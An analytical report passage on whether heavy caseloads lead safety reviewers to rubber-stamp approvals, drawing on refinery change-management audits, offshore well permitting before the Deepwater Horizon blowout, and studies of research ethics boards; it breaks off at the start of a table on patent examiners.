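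So we can learn a good deal from these inspections about missing reviews, but much less about careless ones. An inspector can prove that a company has no form for a new valve, but it is much harder to prove that an engineer barely read the form. A refinery full of rubber-stamped MOCs could therefore look better in such an inspection than one with a few honest omissions. The figures are also old, and they don't include the number of MOCs, so we can't calculate a failure rate.

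Accident databases are even less help. Laughland searched the European Commission's register of major accidents and found that only four of 891 reports from 38 years were explicitly about management of change (MOC). He says nobody had used an MOC in any of the four. He found the low number hard to believe and blamed the generally very poor quality of the entries.

More recent evidence comes from Contra Costa Health, a county regulator in California that has inspected the Martinez refinery repeatedly. Anonymous complaints and a year of incidents prompted an unannounced inspection, and four engineers worked on it full time at the refinery from late December 2023 to late January 2024. According to Contra Costa Health's *Final Findings from December 2023 Unannounced Inspection at PBF Martinez Refining Company* (2024), they reviewed 14 process-safety MOCs and the 14 related pre-startup reviews,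 checked six of the changes in the field, and found no deficiencies in the MOC or pre-startup review programs.

This is a real point in the refinery's favor, and a useful reminder that audits don't always turn up a mess. But 14 is a small sample. If the inspectors had picked the MOCs at random, the highest rate of deficient ones, $p$, that would still be compatible with finding none (at 95 per cent confidence) is given by

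$$(1-p)^{14} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 19\%.$$

The sample is consistent with almost one MOC in five being deficient. The inspectors also describe checking that the necessary reviews, authorizations, documents and team members were in place, which is different from repeating the hazard review.

The county's full audit in 2024 was broader, with up to 444 questions. Contra Costa Health's *Safety Audit Summary*, dated July 2025, lists 26 required corrective actions and 35 optional ones across all the refinery's safety programs. For management of change, it reports that some records of organizational changes and some MOCs tied to operating procedures lacked documentation of required training. It gives no number for either, and no count of overdue MOCs. In August 2025, slides from Contra Costa Health described another full audit of the refinery, this time by an outside contractor,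 ERG.

Inspectors can catch a bad approval by examining the substance of a change. NOPSEMA's *The Regulator* (2021), a magazine from Australia's offshore petroleum safety agency, describes two operators that used MOCs to justify running with more risk. One had a leak in the hydraulic system that worked an underwater gas valve. Instead of fixing the leak, the operator used an MOC to bypass the system and lock the valve open, so the valve could no longer shut off the gas. The other put off replacing degraded fire protection on a pressure vessel and declared that the protection was not safety critical. NOPSEMA required both operators to deal with the risk, and both reversed their changes.

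Both operators seem to have decided what they wanted to do and then used the MOC to support it. Neither had skipped the procedure, so both might have passed a check for missing forms. There is no sign that too many requests were to blame.

### Waiting for review, or waiting to be finished

People in the industry use "MOC backlog" for two different kinds of pending work. The first is requests awaiting a decision. If crews follow the process, those changes haven't been made in the plant. The second is approved changes with unfinished follow-up, such as an uncorrected drawing or a temporary pipe left in place past its removal date. Those changes are already in service, so operators may be relying on wrong information.

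Nearly all the audit evidence concerns unfinished follow-up. Laughland's firm recommended that a chemical plant in the Middle East regularly review its open MOCs, so that temporary changes would not run past their end dates and staff would not carry out unapproved changes. The firm's audits also commonly found poor systems for tracking follow-up actions. OSHA found many refinery hazard-analysis recommendations still unresolved after more than five years. These came from periodic studies rather than MOCs, but they are the same kind of unfinished safety work. Irving's staff say that overload can cause a backlog of requests awaiting review, but they don't say how large it is.

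A long queue of undecided requests is fairly direct evidence that reviewers are overloaded. Late follow-up might also be a sign of overload if the experts who review changes have to do the follow-up too, but it can have other causes. At Martinez, the county found hazard-analysis recommendations from 2018 that had stayed open for more than a year. According to Contra Costa Health's *Preliminary Determination* (2021), the refinery's leaders knew that the people assigned to the recommendations could not resolve them, but chose not to reassign the work or offer alternatives until the one-year legal limit had passed. The refinery had a different owner at the time, and the decision is better evidence about its management than about anyone's workload.

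The Center for Chemical Process Safety treats delay and poor review as warning signs of a catastrophe. Its guide for safety professionals and plant operators, AIChE's *Recognizing Catastrophic Incident Warning Signs in the Process Industries* (2011), has 22 signs under risk analysis and management of change (MOC), according to the contents list on the bookseller Kriso's page. They include a backlog of incomplete MOC items, excessive delay in closing MOC actions, reviews that lack structure and rigor, temporary changes that become permanent without an MOC, and risk assessments that support decisions already made. The last sign fits the Australian cases well.

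None of the 22 headings mentions the number of requests per reviewer. The closest is the sign "Everyone is too busy", in the chapter on leadership and culture.

Falling backlogs also need careful interpretation. Laughland cites a company that cut its uncompleted MOCs from 120 to zero by 2007, but we can't tell from the count whether staff finished the tasks properly or just closed the files. A plant can also keep its overdue list short by never assigning follow-up work. Irving's software tracked actions well once someone had assigned them, but most of the refinery's MOCs had none assigned, so their unfinished work could never show up as overdue.

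## Offshore well permits in New Orleans before the Deepwater Horizon blowout

The Irving Oil paper attributed some rubber-stamping to overloaded experts but did not count the requests waiting for them. Better figures exist for a US government office in New Orleans, whose engineers approved changes to oil and gas wells in the Gulf of Mexico. By 2010 companies were filing more requests than those engineers could process.

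The office belonged to the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling. The department renamed the agency in June 2010. Investigators looked into the office because it had also approved BP's plans for the Macondo well, which blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon on 20 April 2010. The blowout killed 11 people and released nearly five million barrels of oil.

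The official investigations do not support the conclusion that the office approved Macondo without proper review because it was overloaded. The engineers with the backlog and the engineer who approved Macondo handled different permits, and the weaknesses in the Macondo reviews had more to do with limited expertise and thin regulations than with the backlog.

### Ten more requests a week than the office could process

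A company needs an approved application for permit to drill before it starts a well. Once the well is producing, any modification needs an application for permit to modify (APM), from replacing equipment to plugging the well permanently. Companies file APMs throughout a well's life, so the number of APMs can rise even when nobody is drilling more wells.

Hurricanes damaged many wells in 2004 and 2005. The Interior Department's Office of Inspector General reported in *A New Horizon* (2010) that applications for permit to modify in the New Orleans district rose 71 per cent, from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009. Repairs account for part of the increase. An agency employee also said that plugging an intact well cost about $100,000, while repairing and plugging a damaged one cost $10 million to $15 million. Companies therefore had good reason to plug vulnerable wells before the next storm, and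 delaying those requests also created a safety risk.

By mid-2010 the office was receiving ten more APMs a week than it could process. If they were still arriving at the 2009 rate of about 41 a week, its review capacity was roughly

$$41 - 10 = 31 \text{ requests a week.}$$

That would have covered the 24 a week of 2005, but it was only three-quarters of what the office now needed.

The engineer who specialized in work-overs (jobs on existing wells) estimated the backlog at 400 requests, or two months of reviews. Two months looks optimistic, because at 31 a week the office would need about 13 weeks to clear 400 requests, even if companies filed no new ones.

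Some of the backlog of 400 built up after the blowout. The investigators finished their fieldwork at the end of July 2010, and the engineer told them that closer scrutiny of APMs since the accident had made the delays worse. At a shortfall of ten a week, a backlog of 400 takes 40 weeks to build up, so the office had probably fallen behind before April.

Two engineers reviewed the work-over requests. As a stopgap, the office gave the work-over engineer an extra hour of duty every weekday, plus weekend hours. The backlog kept growing, and the engineer could no longer attend training or take leave. Colleagues had trained to cover for one another but had too much work of their own.

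### Night calls, and operators who tried another office

Offshore crews work around the clock and often want to make changes when the office is closed. The New Orleans office received 15 to 20 after-hours calls a week, which its senior engineers took turns answering on a cell phone.

For security reasons, the agency had advised these engineers not to open the permit databases from home, which left them without the application form or the well's history. One engineer described writing down what the caller said and making an educated guess without a technical drawing, and said this usually worked well. Another used the databases on operators' computers when visiting their sites, and saw no sense in banning him from using them at home.

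The calls may have threatened the quality of decisions more than the backlog did. A request in the backlog would eventually reach an engineer who had the file open, while a caller at night could get an immediate decision from someone who had no way to check the caller's account. The inspector general's staff did not report how many of these decisions were wrong, so the engineer's "usually" is the best available estimate.

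The on-call system also let operators shop around for approval. Engineers told the Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board that some operators called one district office after another until somebody agreed (*Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar*, 2010). People at Irving Oil had also avoided unwelcome reviewers, but they did it by not sending them the request.

Both reports describe one case from the drilling moratorium that followed the blowout. An operator asked the on-call engineer in New Orleans for a "departure", which is permission to deviate from a regulation. The engineer told the operator to wait. The operator then called the district office in Houma, Louisiana, and got approval. The New Orleans engineer contacted the operator and refused again, but the operator went ahead, and the agency shut down the facility the next day.

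In this case the agency caught the problem because the first engineer followed up. An engineer who cannot open the database cannot easily tell that a colleague has just refused the same request. Neither report includes a count of how often operators took a refused request to another engineer, which can happen even when offices are not busy. The Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board recommended, among other things, after-hours database access, procedures to prevent "engineer shopping", and considering whether to require operators to file foreseeable requests during office hours.

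### The missing link between workload and bad approvals

The Office of Inspector General found no evidence that the increased workload had led to improper approvals, but it warned that fatigue and pressure from operators for faster reviews could make mistakes more likely.

This deserves a lot of weight because the investigators were looking for weaknesses, had interviewed 26 employees who worked directly on permits, and criticized the agency freely on other matters. If someone had shown them a dangerous APM that a tired engineer had signed, they would have had good reason to report it.

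The permitting chapter relies on interviews, documents and a review of several departures. It does not describe anyone re-examining a sample of approved APMs, and an engineer who overlooked a fault could not have mentioned it in an interview. The New Orleans figures therefore show that requests outgrew reviewers and work piled up, but not whether the approvals got worse.

The investigators did find approvals they considered unjustified in a different part of the permit system. Since 2005 the Gulf region had approved 3,370 drilling permits, of which 675 (20 per cent) included at least one departure, for a total of 2,414 departures. Operators had to justify each one, but often had not done so in the departures the investigators reviewed. Several of these let operators test the blind shear rams every 14 days instead of every seven. Blind shear rams are the blades in a well's blowout preventer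 that are meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency.

An engineer could have quickly sent back a request that gave no justification, much like the forms with blank answers at Williams Geismar. The investigators did not attribute these approvals to workload, and they recommended a standard procedure for reviewing departures. MMS staff told a later inquiry that certain exemptions for deepwater wells, mostly on testing blowout preventers, had become routine, and habit could lead to the same approvals even when reviewers are not busy.

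### Three permits in 24 hours

Five weeks after the blowout, *BP Revised Permits Before Blast* (Gold, Casselman and Tamman, 2010) reported in the Wall Street Journal that BP had filed three successive changes to the Macondo permits within 24 hours and that MMS had approved one of them in under five minutes. Of more than 2,200 wells drilled in the Gulf since 2004, only one other had had three revisions in a day, and it was in 48 feet of water, compared with nearly 5,000 feet at Macondo.

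The changes concerned the production casing, the last length of steel pipe to go into the well. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found mistakes in all three forms.

| Filed | Purpose | Time to approval | Mistakes on the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April, 8:34 p.m. | Run a single pipe from the sea floor to the reservoir | Overnight, until 8:13 a.m. | Three conflicting descriptions of the pipe's width; cement volume far too low |
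| 15 April, 9:54 a.m. | Correct the width | 7 minutes | A section of pipe already in the well left out; cement volume far too low |
| 15 April, 2:35 p.m. | Restore the missing section | About 4½ minutes | Cement volume far too low |

The commission's staff list all three as drilling permit applications, so they were not part of the 400-request backlog. The confusion arises because, under the regulations, a company that changed its drilling plans also had to file an "application for permit to modify". But in the agency's electronic system, such a filing became a "revised permit to drill", according to the *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) by the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, the new name for MMS.

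The drilling permits also went to a different person, New Orleans's one designated drilling engineer, who reviewed several hundred a year. At 400 a year, he would have reviewed about eight a week, far fewer than the number of APMs arriving at the office. He prioritized permits based partly on what the rig was doing, which helps explain how BP could get an answer in minutes while other companies waited months for the same office.

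Five minutes may have been long enough to review the third form, because the engineer had approved nearly the same document that morning and BP was adding to the form a pipe that was already in the well. A BP engineer later blamed the repeated corrections on an inexperienced employee's typing errors.

But the cement figure suggests the engineer was not reading closely. All three forms gave 150 cubic feet, or about 26 barrels, when BP planned to pump 60. The lower volume would have fallen far short of MMS's rule on how much of the pipe the cement must cover, which MMS staff said was the only cementing rule they routinely checked. BP had in effect run a small seeded test by accident, and the same reviewer missed the error three times, including on the first form, which was approved after an overnight wait.

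Closer reading would probably not have prevented the blowout. According to the commission's staff, none of the errors proved consequential, and BP corrected most of them before proceeding. The regulations did not restrict the single-pipe design, so the engineer had no specific rule to cite against it. Gold and colleagues had reported experts' concern that this design gave less protection against gas rising outside the pipe. The commission's staff later concluded that the oil and gas had come up the inside, through failed cement at the bottom. The design may still have affected the cement job, but rejecting it would not have blocked the route the gas took.

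### The request of 16 April

BP's next filing with MMS, on 16 April, was more important. It set out the procedure for temporarily abandoning the well, which means sealing it so that the rig can leave and another can come later to produce the oil. BP wanted to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the sea floor, although the regulations allowed no more than 1,000. It gave its reasons in 40 words. The main one was to avoid damaging the seat of a lockdown sleeve, a device that fastens the casing to the wellhead. MMS approved the request in less than 90 minutes.

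The plug's depth was dangerous because the crew first had to remove heavy drilling mud, which helps to hold back the oil and gas. BP planned to replace about 8,300 feet of it with lighter seawater before adding any further barrier. The well would then depend on the cement at the bottom, which failed. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling listed the deep plug in a table of decisions that increased the risk when a less risky alternative was available.

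MMS could grant such an exception only if the alternative was at least as safe as the normal rule. The official who granted it had called BP and accepted that the sleeve required a deep plug, but he admitted he had no training or expertise in lockdown sleeve procedures. Neither he nor the regulations addressed relying on a single barrier, or whether BP could set the plug in mud instead of seawater. This counts as rubber-stamping even though he asked a question, because a review that didn't consider the barriers could not have found the fault.

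More time alone might not have changed his answer. He would also have needed more information from BP and a colleague who understood the equipment. BP's full drilling program ran to over 100 pages, but its original permit application condensed the program to one. Some MMS staff noticed risks in Macondo's design but kept quiet because they saw their job as checking compliance. One feared he might be held responsible if he recommended a design and it caused problems.

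The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement concluded that neither its engineer's approval of the Macondo drilling permit nor the departures granted with it were a cause of the blowout. The bureau was judging its own staff, and its conclusions do not settle whether a refusal on 16 April would have made a difference. In the same report, the bureau found that BP's decision to install the sleeve during temporary abandonment increased the risks of removing the mud and setting the plug. Refusing the deep plug would at least have forced BP to reconsider that plan four days before the accident.

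### BP's own reviews

In addition to MMS review, BP had its own management of change (MOC) process, but it covered departures from the approved well plan, not procedures such as temporary abandonment. BP used the process for only three decisions in the roughly two months after the Deepwater Horizon took over the drilling in February, a workload that could hardly have overwhelmed the reviewers.

Filing an MOC did not guarantee a useful review either. Senior managers approved one dated 14 April that covered the production casing and its cement. According to the third volume of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), it listed the danger of fracturing the rock during cementing but did not discuss the difficulties of foamed cement, a mixture lightened with gas. BP had warned in its own guidance that foamed cement underground might differ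 significantly from its design, and had told engineers to evaluate the risk well by well. The MOC also did not mention that the rig crew needed to watch more carefully for a failed barrier.

Other changes skipped review because BP treated them as replacements in kind. It made foamed cement from cement left over from an earlier well, which contained an additive that suppresses foam. It also used leftover material, designed to plug cracks in the rock, as a spacer to keep fluids apart in the well. Nobody had tested the material for that purpose, and it was liable to clog the lines used for the negative pressure test, which checks whether the cement is holding. On the day of the blowout, the crew wrongly concluded from that test that the well was sealed.

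The BP team leader responsible for starting a management of change (MOC) review said he had not considered the changes to the abandonment plan significant, and that the team had experience with negative tests. Transocean, which owned the rig, had a policy requiring formal reviews of changed procedures but produced no MOCs while drilling the well. At the time, no federal rule required either company to have an MOC process offshore, though the regulator has since introduced such a rule.

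Macondo therefore looks like the refinery with suspiciously few MOCs. Time pressure is a plausible reason, since people can be too rushed to write a request even when reviewers have plenty of time to read it. BP was paying about $533,000 a day for the rig, and the well was at least 38 days behind schedule. BP's staff almost uniformly denied that this affected them, but the commission's staff thought it reasonable to infer that it had influenced decisions, consciously or not.

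### Slower reviews, and pressure to speed them up

After the blowout, the government introduced new safety requirements and, in October 2011, made a separate safety bureau responsible for drilling permits. The new requirements initially made permit reviews take more time and staff, according to *Oil and Gas Management* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

If each APM took 25% longer to review, an office that had managed 31 a week would manage about 25. With 41 arriving each week, it would fall behind by 16 a week instead of ten. Hiring enough engineers was difficult. The inspector general had already found that the oil industry's higher salaries limited the supply of qualified engineers in the agency's Pacific region. In 2012 GAO reported that the department still had trouble hiring, training and keeping staff, and had no current strategic workforce plan.

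The fourth volume of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's Macondo report describes an October 2011 hearing on the accident investigation, at which members of a congressional committee chided the regulator's director for not doing more to speed up permit reviews. His successor faced similar questions in 2012 from representatives worried about fuel prices and rigs leaving for Brazil. The board was concerned that the safety regulator still belonged to a department responsible for promoting production and collecting revenue from it. The hearings are evidence of pressure on reviewers after the blowout, but they offer little evidence of how well reviewers had worked before it.

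GAO did not evaluate whether the new policies had reduced the risks of drilling, because many had not been in force long enough.

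## Research ethics boards and biosafety committees under heavy caseloads

The investigators in New Orleans could count the permits waiting for an engineer but couldn't measure how much attention each one received. Research committees are easier to observe because they meet at a fixed time with an agenda, so anyone in the room can divide the length of the meeting by the number of items. Two large government-funded studies of institutional review boards (IRBs) appeared in the United States in June 1998. One concluded that the boards' effectiveness was in jeopardy and the other that they were working well, but the studies agree more closely on the facts than these conclusions suggest.

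### Ninety-one items in two and a half hours

The Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US health department (HHS), published a pessimistic study, *Institutional Review Boards*, in 1998. Its staff gathered information from representatives of about 75 boards, visited six large academic health centers and sat in on meetings. At the sites they studied, initial reviews of new studies had risen by an average of 42 per cent in five years. Some boards were handling more than 2,000 protocols, or research plans. In the mid-1970s, when the system was new, boards had reviewed an average of 43 proposals a year. Many boards had no more staff or money than before the increase.

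The most recent meetings at the six centers typically lasted about two and a half hours. On average, the agenda held 18 initial reviews, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments to approved studies and 21 reports of harm to subjects. That works out at

$$\frac{150 \text{ minutes}}{18 + 9 + 43 + 21 \text{ items}} \approx 1.6 \text{ minutes per item.}$$

Boards do not divide their time evenly, and an expedited review, which one member can approve outside the meeting, may need only a mention. But even if a board had spent the whole meeting on its 18 new studies, each would have had about eight minutes. The inspector general's staff also cite a 1996 GAO report, which said that some boards may spend only one to two minutes per study.

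Studies already under way got the least attention. Federal rules at the time required boards to review each one at least once a year. At one meeting that the staff observed, the board approved several annual reviews and amendments in the last 15 minutes. One member said he read the annual summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if nobody had. A review like that could find little besides a death, which makes it close to rubber-stamping.

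Boards could also approve new studies with little debate. Many boards assigned members to read each study and summarize it for the rest, and some had little or no discussion unless an assigned reader raised a concern.

These observations come closer to showing that heavy caseloads make review less thorough than anything from the refineries or the offshore permit office, because the staff watched tired boards hurry through their agendas. But the staff did not audit any board or re-examine the studies it had approved, and they said they were not claiming widespread harm to subjects. Associations of IRB professionals and medical colleges complained that some of the wording was too alarmist and went further than the method justified. The office changed some terms but kept its conclusion. In Brown's *Final Report on Low-Volume Institutional Review Boards* (1998), the inspector general noted that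 the findings were particularly relevant to academic health centers that focus on research.

Nearly two years later, the office found that federal agencies had enacted few of its recommended reforms, CancerNetwork reported. At one hospital, the number of protocols needing full-board review rose from 30 in 1999 to 90 in 2003, and the hospital hired more administrative staff, according to Relias Media's *Supply and demand*. RAND's *Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics*, which describes boards before new federal rules took effect in 2019, says that many had also taken on roles beyond protecting subjects. Because every study had to pass through the IRB, institutions found it a convenient place to make sure that other reviews happened.

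### How the busiest boards spent their time

The optimistic study, *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491* (Bell, Whiton and Connelly, 1998), came from a consultancy working for NIH. Bell and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 researchers, board chairs, members, administrators and institutional officials. The sample represented 491 boards at institutions with a standing federal agreement to follow the rules on human subjects.

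In one year beginning around 1995, these boards conducted about 284,000 reviews of all kinds. The busiest tenth did 37 per cent of them, more than 2,000 per board. This uneven load let Bell and colleagues compare boards that had very different caseloads but followed the same federal rules.

| | Busiest tenth of boards | Least busy tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting time per full-board initial review | about 3 minutes | 21 minutes |
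| Everyone's working time per initial review | 7.1 hours | 14.9 hours |
| Members' share of that working time | 26% | 47% |
| Administrative staff's share | 49% | 7% |
| Members per board | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Hours each member gave per year | 108 | 28 |

The drop from 21 minutes to three covers only meeting time, which, Bell and colleagues point out, excludes the reading beforehand. Total working time per new study fell by only about half. They think the busiest boards saved time mainly through their administrative staff, who presumably checked files for completeness and left members less to do.

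That is a sensible way to run an office, and it explains some of the difference. But a staff member who finds a missing form has not judged whether a drug's risks are acceptable. Multiplying the total hours by the members' share gives the time that members, between them, spent on each new study:

$$7.1 \times 0.26 \approx 1.8 \text{ hours} \qquad \text{against} \qquad 14.9 \times 0.47 \approx 7.0 \text{ hours.}$$

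Members of the busiest boards therefore spent about a quarter as much time on each study. These hours are rough because they come from questionnaires, and Bell and colleagues had to estimate how members split their time from how chairs said they split their own.

Easier cases do not seem to explain the gap. Busy boards used exemptions and expedited review more often, and these take less time. But among boards that used these routes less than average, the busier ones still spent 8.1 hours on an initial review, compared with 16.1 hours for the quieter ones. Researchers at the busier boards were also more likely to do clinical or biomedical work, which one would expect to need more scrutiny.

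Larger boards also spend less per review. Relias Media's *Research tries to get a handle on IRB costs and variability* describes a study in which each review action cost $2,781 at small boards and $187 at large ones. Part of this difference is ordinary efficiency, because a large board can spread the cost of an office and a computer system over far more studies, but a board that stopped reading protocols would also have low costs.

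### Members who put in more hours

Reviewers can also absorb a rising load by working longer, as the New Orleans engineer did on weekends. A member who reads protocols all Sunday may still examine each one as carefully as a colleague elsewhere who has only one to read.

Longer hours protect the quality of review only if they keep up with the number of applications. If a member works seven times the hours but receives ten times the applications, each application gets 30 per cent less time. In the Bell survey, members of the busiest boards worked nearly four times as many hours as members of the least busy boards, and the busiest boards had almost twice as many members, yet each new study still got less of their members' time.

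This has limits because most members do the work on top of another job. The inspector general's staff found that hospitals under pressure to cut costs were leaving physicians less time for it.

Adding members to a board may help less than it appears to. *The Silent Majority*, a study of meetings at eight of the 25 academic medical centers with the most NIH funding, found that chairs and assigned reviewers contributed substantially to the discussion of protocols, while other members contributed little. A board of 20 may therefore give a protocol only two careful readings. The study concludes that smaller boards might work just as well. If so, an institution could split a board of 20 into two boards of ten and hold twice as many meetings with the same people. But each protocol would then have fewer members who might notice a problem outside the assigned reviewers' fields.

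### Signs that quality held up

Bell and colleagues also asked members about their workload. Only 4 per cent thought a heavy workload might be compromising their reviews, while 47 per cent called it heavy but manageable and 46 per cent considered it appropriate. Among researchers, who had less reason to rate the boards favourably, 83 per cent agreed that their IRB protected the rights and welfare of subjects.

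The boards clearly did more than sign off on protocols. About a third approved no protocols as submitted that year, and 43 per cent of researchers had changed their protocol because of issues the board raised. In an earlier survey from the 1970s, boards modified or asked for more information on about 50 per cent of projects, according to the National Academies. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they show no sign that scrutiny collapsed as caseloads grew.

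Bell and colleagues compared the busier half of the boards with the quieter half and found no statistically significant difference on most of their measures of adequacy. This is the best evidence against the inspector general's diagnosis. If overload had turned busy boards into rubber stamps, the researchers they reviewed should have reported noticeably fewer changes.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Splitting the boards into a busier half and a less busy half groups the overloaded ones with many that were merely active. Also, among researchers who changed something, 78 per cent changed the consent form, which tells subjects what they are agreeing to. Clear forms matter a great deal, but a hurried reviewer can spot difficult wording much faster than a flaw in a dosing schedule, so a busy board could keep returning forms for rewording long after it had stopped looking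 hard at the risks.

Members' opinions have a similar problem, since reviewers do not know what they missed. One member surveyed called the board "very efficient" because it got through an average of 40 studies a month in less than two hours, which is under three minutes per study.

### The fictitious device of 2009

In 1998 the advocacy group Public Citizen suggested giving the same standardized protocol to different institutional review boards (IRBs) and comparing how they handled it. A decade later the Government Accountability Office did something similar at the request of a House committee. According to BioWorld, Representative Bart Stupak said the committee wanted to know, among other things, "whether IRBs are rubber stamping research studies".

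Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the Food and Drug Administration's examples of a "significant risk" product. The investigators sent a deliberately vague protocol to three independent boards, which are private and separate from the organizations whose research they review.

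Two boards asked for more information than the investigators could provide. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol. A member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The third, Coast IRB, considered the protocol at a full board meeting and asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. After the investigators rewrote the form, the board approved the study 7–0. The minutes described the device as "probably very safe". GAO had falsely stated that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and the board took this as a reason not to assess the risk. A search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance.

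Coast improved the document's wording but accepted the claim that mattered, as a hurried board might. But Kutz does not report how many studies the board handled or how long it spent on this one. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* puts Coast's active trials at about 300, but the workload can't be judged from that figure without knowing the members' hours. The test therefore cannot show that caseload was to blame.

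Commercial pressure is a more plausible explanation. Sponsors can choose among independent boards, and Coast advertised its speed. GAO also set up a fake board of its own, promising "Fast Approval!", and soon received a protocol from one real company and inquiries from five others. But the two boards that rejected the device were also commercial, so this pressure cannot be the whole explanation. The device test does directly show weak checking, because Coast did not look up a fact that it could have verified quickly and that its whole decision depended on.

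GAO's seeded test included only three boards. Two caught the faulty protocol, a catch rate of 67 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 21 to 94. GAO also picked boards with relatively light paperwork, which may not be typical. None of the three questioned the forged license or the invented résumé that GAO had also planted. To measure the effect of caseload, GAO would have had to send the same protocol to a group of busy boards and a group of quiet ones.

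The volume of work is clearer at the health department's own office, where GAO registered its fake board and then obtained a federal assurance for its fake company. An assurance is a declaration that research will follow the rules, and researchers need one before they can get federal money. The office had three employees for about 600 registrations and applications a month, or roughly ten per person every working day. Its director said he would need more staff to consider, as the law required, whether the boards named in applications were adequate. But more staff would not have fixed the problem, because department officials said they would not consider further evaluation worthwhile even with more resources. They did not regard the assurance as a meaningful protection.

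### Inspectors who see a board every 17 years

Coast closed after the test, but independent boards as a group reviewed a growing share of research on certain investigational drugs, from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Their number fell over the same period, largely because companies merged.

The think tank IFP regards this concentration as an advantage. A university board may see a particular kind of complex trial once a year, while an independent board sees hundreds of similar ones. Experience is also a plausible alternative explanation for the Bell figures, since reviewers who have handled many similar trials may need less time for each and still know where the faults usually are. Review fatigue would also shorten reviews, so review hours alone don't show whether experience or fatigue is the cause.

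Federal rules have pushed in the same direction by requiring, since 2020, that most HHS-supported research at more than one institution use a single board. In the Bell survey, 23 per cent of protocols went through two or more boards, so the rule should free a good deal of reviewers' time. But it also removes the second opinion, and in GAO's test another board caught what Coast had missed.

Inspectors are unlikely to make up for this. The FDA carried out an average of 133 board inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, down from a little under 200 in 1997. At that rate, it would take about 17 years to inspect each of the country's roughly 2,300 boards once. The health department's Office for Human Research Protections aims for only three or four routine inspections a year. GAO recommended that both agencies assess each year whether they inspect enough boards, and the department agreed.

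These inspections test whether a board follows the regulations. Coast's meeting had seven voting members, a written record and a revised consent form, so an inspector who looked only at procedure might well have found little wrong with the approval.

### Biosafety committees

Like IRBs, institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) bring scientists and outside members together to vote on protocols. They may be more exposed to a surge in requests, because they have no equivalent of expedited review. In the Bell survey, IRBs sent 58 per cent of initial reviews to the full board and expedited 25 per cent. Without expedited review, the full board would have faced 83 per cent, or 43 per cent more initial reviews.

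The surveys of IRBs do not measure how heavy IBC caseloads are. Bell and colleagues found that people generally considered the burden of IRB rules reasonable, even compared with other regulations such as those on biosafety, but this is an opinion about regulation rather than a count of protocols.

It should now be possible to estimate how much meeting time IBCs give each protocol, because US institutions have had to publish the minutes of their IBC meetings since 2025. If the minutes list the protocols and the start and end times, anyone can repeat the calculation for the six academic centers. Twelve protocols in a two-hour meeting, for example, would get at most ten minutes each on average. If the minutes also record requested changes, readers can check whether committees request fewer when agendas are long. The minutes won't show whether anyone read the protocols beforehand, and the Bell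 survey found that most of the work took place then. And because an IBC approves a protocol rather than every experiment under it, the minutes would show little about a long series of experiments planned by AI.

NIH's draft reform would reduce the full committee's load by letting single members approve some lower-risk work, but would add to it by widening the committees' remit. If the committee with 12 protocols could pass five of them to single members, the other seven would get 17 minutes each. If the wider remit then brought in eight more that needed the full committee, the agenda would grow to 15 and the time for each would drop to eight minutes. Many committees already review other biohazards and would see a smaller increase, so the reform could easily relieve some institutions and overload others. Capping the agenda would preserve the time per protocol but create a queue.

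### The missing measure of protection

Research ethics boards exist to protect people from harm, but almost no research measures whether they do. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covered 198 papers on research ethics review. Of these, 74 per cent assessed administrative processes and 52 per cent reported the views of board members. Only seven papers studied research participants.

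GAO found that neither the FDA nor the Office for Human Research Protections had assessed how well IRB reviews protect subjects, partly because no validated measures exist. The effect of these reviews is hard to measure because sponsors, researchers and safety monitors also protect subjects. When nobody is hurt in a trial, the board's review may have made no difference.

The effect of load on review quality is mostly an inference. The Bell survey shows fairly convincingly that members of busy boards spend less time on each study, so it is reasonable to expect them to miss more. How much more is unknown, and it could be very little if less busy boards waste the extra time. One board member in the survey complained that discussions ran too long because "many members enjoy hearing themselves talk".

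Boards are no better able to judge their own success. When the inspector general's staff asked officials why they believed their IRB was successful, the officials almost always cited the lack of serious problems or complaints. Few boards asked subjects or their families about their experience.

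## Patent examiners and warrant judges: what less time per case does to decisions

Members of the busiest research boards spent about a quarter as much time on each new study as members of the least busy ones, but the boards also had different members and reviewed different studies. A fairer comparison would follow the same reviewers as their time per case changed. This is possible at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which usually expects patent examiners to finish each application in fewer hours after they are promoted to a higher grade.

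### Promotions that come with less time

An examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent, largely by searching for "prior art", the earlier patents and publications that might show that the idea is old or obvious. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman put the average time per application at 19 hours, including the search, the written decision and the arguments with the applicant's attorney.

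US law presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner who runs out of time before finding and explaining a good reason to refuse must grant the patent. A shortage of time should therefore produce more grants, rather than an increase in both wrongful grants and wrongful refusals.

The patent office sets the hours an examiner gets for each application by technology and by the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale, the general schedule (GS). Each promotion cuts those hours by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, so an examiner at GS-14 gets about half as long as one at GS-7. The last two columns of the table show the rise in the grant rate from its level at GS-7, in percentage points.

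| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate | Rise after adjusting for years of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
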